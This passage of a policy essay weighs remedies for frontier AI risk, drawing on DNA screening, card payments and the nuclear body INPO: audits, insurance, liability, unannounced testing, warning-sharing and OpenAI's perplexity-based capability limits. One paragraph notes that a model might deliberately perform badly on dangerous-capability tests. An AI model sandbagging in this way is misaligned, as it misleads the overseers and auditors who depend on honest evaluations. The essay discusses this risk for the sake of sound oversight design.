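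Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, whose index had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier. The two judgements are compatible, since a C+ can be the highest grade and still not be good enough. But the statement singled out Anthropic, which had disclosed a great deal about its own failures, even though the index had given three other companies an F. If publicity falls mainly on the developers that promise and disclose the most, others may conclude that it is safer to promise less.

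## Which remedies from DNA, payments and hash-sharing could work for frontier AI?

Outside testing and wider sharing of warnings could start soonest, because some developers already do a little of both. Companies that refuse to join a scheme would face more pressure if careless developers were cut off from something they need or had to pay for the harm they cause, but governments or insurers would have to act first. Free tools would mostly help small companies that already want to be careful. None of these remedies could recall a dangerous model once people had downloaded it.

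### Making safety a condition of doing business

A shop needs an acquirer to take cards, and under the new US policy a DNA company needs certification to sell to federally funded laboratories. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar conditions for selling AI to governments. Before a government bought AI for a sensitive use such as health or defence, the developer would have to pass an audit by an accredited auditor. Governments would also require developers they buy from to have insurance that explicitly covers harm from AI.

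A purchasing rule has no effect on a developer that doesn't want the government's business. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has not prioritized selling its models. They therefore call such rules a starting point, and discuss a law that would require audits of every developer above a certain size.

Computing power is harder to do without. A cloud company could check a developer before renting it the chips to train a large model, much as an acquirer checks a merchant. But the largest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, build AI themselves and have invested in other developers. Cliq kept serving merchants its bank had told it to drop, because they brought in so much of its business, and a cloud company could be tempted to do the same for a customer that spends billions. The check would also miss developers that own their data centres.

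*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that nuclear insurers already use INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Insurers may also pay for precautions that their customers would neglect. A blog post from the Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbours. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood has a reason to count that benefit, even though the owner does not.

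At the moment, though, insurers are cutting back their coverage of AI. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Even these exclusions could help a little, because a business that knows it will bear the loss has a reason to prefer an audited model. This is partly why Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly what policies cover. They expect insurance to work better for everyday failures of deployed AI than for the risks of developing frontier models, which are much more uncertain.

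The US government may already control whether American developers can release frontier models. ARI (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases on criteria it has not specified. If so, developers have little idea of how to comply. The group wants the federal government to hold every large developer's published safety framework to minimum standards instead.

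### Making the party without safeguards pay

Under the chip-card rule, whichever side had not upgraded paid for counterfeit fraud. Some people have proposed almost the reverse for AI, a legal shield for developers that take certain precautions, such as submitting to an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit would make almost everyone worse off. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a customer deliberately misuses a model and the developer could not plausibly have prevented it, even by following best practice.

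Unlike the card rule, a liability shield also leaves the loss with the victim when a developer's model harms someone. When a shop installed a chip terminal, fraud losses moved back to the cardholder's bank, which could afford them. A closer copy of the card rule would keep ordinary liability for audited developers and make it easier to sue unaudited ones.

Liability works less well for very large harms, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $100 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $500 million on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent expected harm worth 20 times its cost.

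US nuclear operators share the cost of a serious accident at any plant, which gives each of them some reason to care about the others' safety. A similar pool could do the same for AI developers, and a law could make those outside the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) pay into it too. Proving who caused the harm would still be difficult. Card networks record which shop took each payment, but investigators might never find out which model had helped an attacker.

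### Testing without notice

In Gujarat, engineers rechecked the auditors' readings without warning, and US officials will test certified DNA suppliers by trying to evade their screening. Testers can similarly test any publicly sold AI model by opening an ordinary account and checking whether the model refuses prohibited requests. They currently risk losing the account or being sued, because such requests may break the developer's terms of service. Brundage and colleagues want developers and lawmakers to protect testers who act in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly.

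An ordinary account reveals little about what happens inside a company, where the tests that led to the hacking incidents of 2026 took place. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work at the company with access similar to an employee's. Because they are already on site, they don't have to announce a visit. US regulators use a similar approach at nuclear plants and the most important banks. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals and has begun working with them. Amodei now wants legislation to cover such evaluators.

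Voluntary arrangements are weak because the developer picks the evaluator. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues against this and favors the model of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund to rate cars, including on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Insurers want accurate ratings because they pay when a car injures someone. An AI version would need insurers that pay for harm from AI, but many are trying to avoid covering it.

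Brundage and colleagues would deal with the problem mainly through rules for auditors. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor, auditors would disclose their financial ties, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. A separate body would audit the auditors. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. The model is the board Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of US public companies.

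They also define four levels of audit, so that readers know how much a favourable result means:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for all frontier developers.
- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on the company's word. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

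Testing AI is harder in one respect than testing a DNA supplier, because a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. The tester may therefore have to hide the test from the model as well as from the company. The tester also has to confirm that the tested model is the one the company uses.

The results matter only if they reach someone who will act on them. Under the White House accord, as Mascellino describes it, the outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. Brundage and colleagues propose also publishing a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair, and sometimes sending the full report to regulators.

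### Could AI have its own INPO?

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for AI from industry safety bodies in nuclear power and aviation. It argues that voluntary bodies can make good use of developers' expertise and money, and it makes recommendations to both national regulators and the FMF.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the co-chairman of a White House commission said it might recommend a body like INPO for offshore drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

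An AI version of INPO would need far more money than the FMF has. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that INPO employs 300 people and borrows about 60 more from the industry. Split among about 360 people, the FMF's operating revenue of $3 million would come to about $8,300 each.

INPO's members also benefit commercially from its work. Research at MIT in 1998 found that it led to fewer unexpected shutdowns, and recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. AI developers have a weaker commercial reason to accept inspections, because an inspection might prevent an expensive incident but could also delay a product while rivals released theirs.

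INPO itself now has trouble getting newcomers to join. Every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member, but Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Most new reactor companies are years away from generating electricity, and some may join later. Oklo, which is backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, hoped to join as early as 2026. An adviser to another company, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit without knowing what the federal regulator would require.

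Meanwhile, the regulator plans to inspect plants less often, partly because it trusts the industry's safety culture. That trust is based on companies that belong to INPO, so it may not be justified for the start-ups. A government that relied on the FMF's members to police themselves would run the same risk with xAI or any new developer.

### Sharing warnings with outsiders

Acquirers can use Mastercard's list of terminated merchants to identify businesses that others have dropped, and Lantern does something similar for accounts linked to child abuse. The Frontier Model Forum has started an AI version by sharing information among its members, and it hopes to include other developers and perhaps governments. But a customer who asks for help with a weapon, without using a jailbreak, may not fit any of the categories that members share.

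A fuller version could work like Lantern. If a developer closed an account over repeated requests for help with a biological weapon, it would send the other companies a few details about the account and the reason for closing it. Each company would then check its own records and decide for itself how to respond. This would look less like an illegal boycott than a shared ban would, and it would limit the damage if the first company had made a mistake, for example by closing a vaccine researcher's account.

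Companies would still want legal protection before they shared any customer data. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* proposes such protection for DNA suppliers, along with strict limits on the data they share. AI developers would probably need stricter limits, because conversations with a chatbot can contain medical, legal and family secrets.

Bringing in outsiders also makes sharing riskier for members. The FMF argues that sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses its value if companies fear that it will help their competitors. Anthropic, for example, is unlikely to send a list of its models' weaknesses to Chinese developers that it accuses of copying those models. Members could share warnings about customers more widely than jailbreaks, since the warnings reveal less about their models. But the warnings also reveal more about individuals, which makes them harder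 to share under privacy law.

### Free tools for small developers

Small platforms can check uploads against the IWF's list for free, and DNA companies can use several free screening tools. The FMF likewise hopes to develop, host and distribute safety tools for the wider industry. For example, a small developer could use them to find out whether its model gives dangerous help in biology, without hiring specialists.

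Giving the tests away would spoil some of them, because developers could train their models on the questions. In biology, the answers may also be too dangerous to publish. The FMF could host the tests instead and return only a score, but a small company may not want a body funded by its largest rivals to have access to an unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues describe an early pilot in which software and secure hardware let a tester evaluate a small language model without either side learning the other's secrets. The method is not yet efficient enough for frontier models.

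Cost is also a weaker excuse in frontier AI, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to test it. Free tools would therefore probably make more difference to companies that adapt or host other developers' open models.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A hash list contains files someone has already confirmed, and DNA companies at least have official lists of organisms to start from. AI developers have no agreed list of dangerous capabilities. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors have no widely accepted criteria detailed enough to use, so an audit may confirm only that a company followed its own rules, however weak. They mention a proposal for governments to set a maximum level of risk and let private bodies work out how to stay below it, but someone would still have to measure the risk.

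The effect of a remedy is easier to measure in payments than in frontier AI. Visa can change a fee and see within months whether fraud falls, but AI catastrophes are too rare to measure this way. If AI had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be a 77% chance of five years without one. If the yearly risk were 0.1%, the chance would be 99.5%. After five years without a catastrophe, a regulator would have little idea which yearly risk was closer to the truth. DNA screening has the same problem, so both fields have to rely on tests and near misses instead of data on losses.

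Open-weight models are the hardest case, because a developer can't cut off users the way an acquirer cuts off a merchant. People run these models on their own machines, where no company checks their requests or receives warnings about them. Audits and conditions therefore have to apply before release. A later fine might deter the next developer, but it wouldn't remove the copies people already have.

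Merchants in most countries accept Visa's rules because they want to take its cards, but no government has similar leverage over AI developers worldwide. Brundage and colleagues single out China as a country that produces many frontier systems but lags on outside assessment. They suggest letting several governments appoint the board that oversees auditors so that more than one country would respect its standards, though it is unclear whether China would want a seat.

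### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

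Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The tester records the probability the model gave each word (in practice, each piece of a word) before seeing it. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, perplexity falls to 5, so a lower score is better.

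OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's scores in November. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his admission that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress. It also quotes a METR employee who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than counting computing power. Developers keep finding ways to train stronger models with the same computing power, so a limit on computing power alone would gradually loosen.

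Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss is a flawed basis for a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models more capable with extra reinforcement learning.

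In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models behave similarly, a limit would at best cut the speed of progress by about half. Ivanov is unsure whether they would, especially if developers under a limit put all their effort into other kinds of training.

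Slower progress would give safety researchers more time, but it would also let developers outside the agreement catch up. The table uses Ivanov's range to show how long catching up would take if an outsider kept going at full speed. The calculation divides the outsider's initial lag by the difference in speed.

| Members' speed under the limit | Outsider starts 6 months behind | Outsider starts 12 months behind |
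|---|---|---|
| 35% of normal | 9 months | 18 months |
| 52% of normal | 13 months | 25 months |
| 75% of normal | 24 months | 48 months |

An outsider might take longer than this to catch up if it had been learning from the members' models. Even so, the more a limit slowed members, the sooner an outsider would catch up, and members would then be under pressure to raise the limit.

Altman and Brockman wrote that every frontier lab should be willing to promise never to surrender humanity's control over its future, and that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind. Constantin points out that they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A company that never joined would face even less risk of punishment. Kaplan's offer of shared measures helps companies that want to cooperate, but better measurement alone gives other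 companies no reason to join.

Amodei's essay, published the same day as OpenAI's proposal, contains two possible answers. The first is that competition spreads good practice. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may influence developers that compete for the same staff, but the only evidence is Amodei's own account, which benefits his company.

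The other answer is legislation, including speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that Amodei warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and may pass a bill, but President Trump could veto it. According to Basu, he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" in September, although the accord they signed that day left open the possibility of future laws.

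An American law could bind xAI and Meta whether or not they agreed with it, but it would have much less effect on DeepSeek or Alibaba. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping American export controls. Chinese developers would then have to accept limits from a country that was also trying to hold them back.
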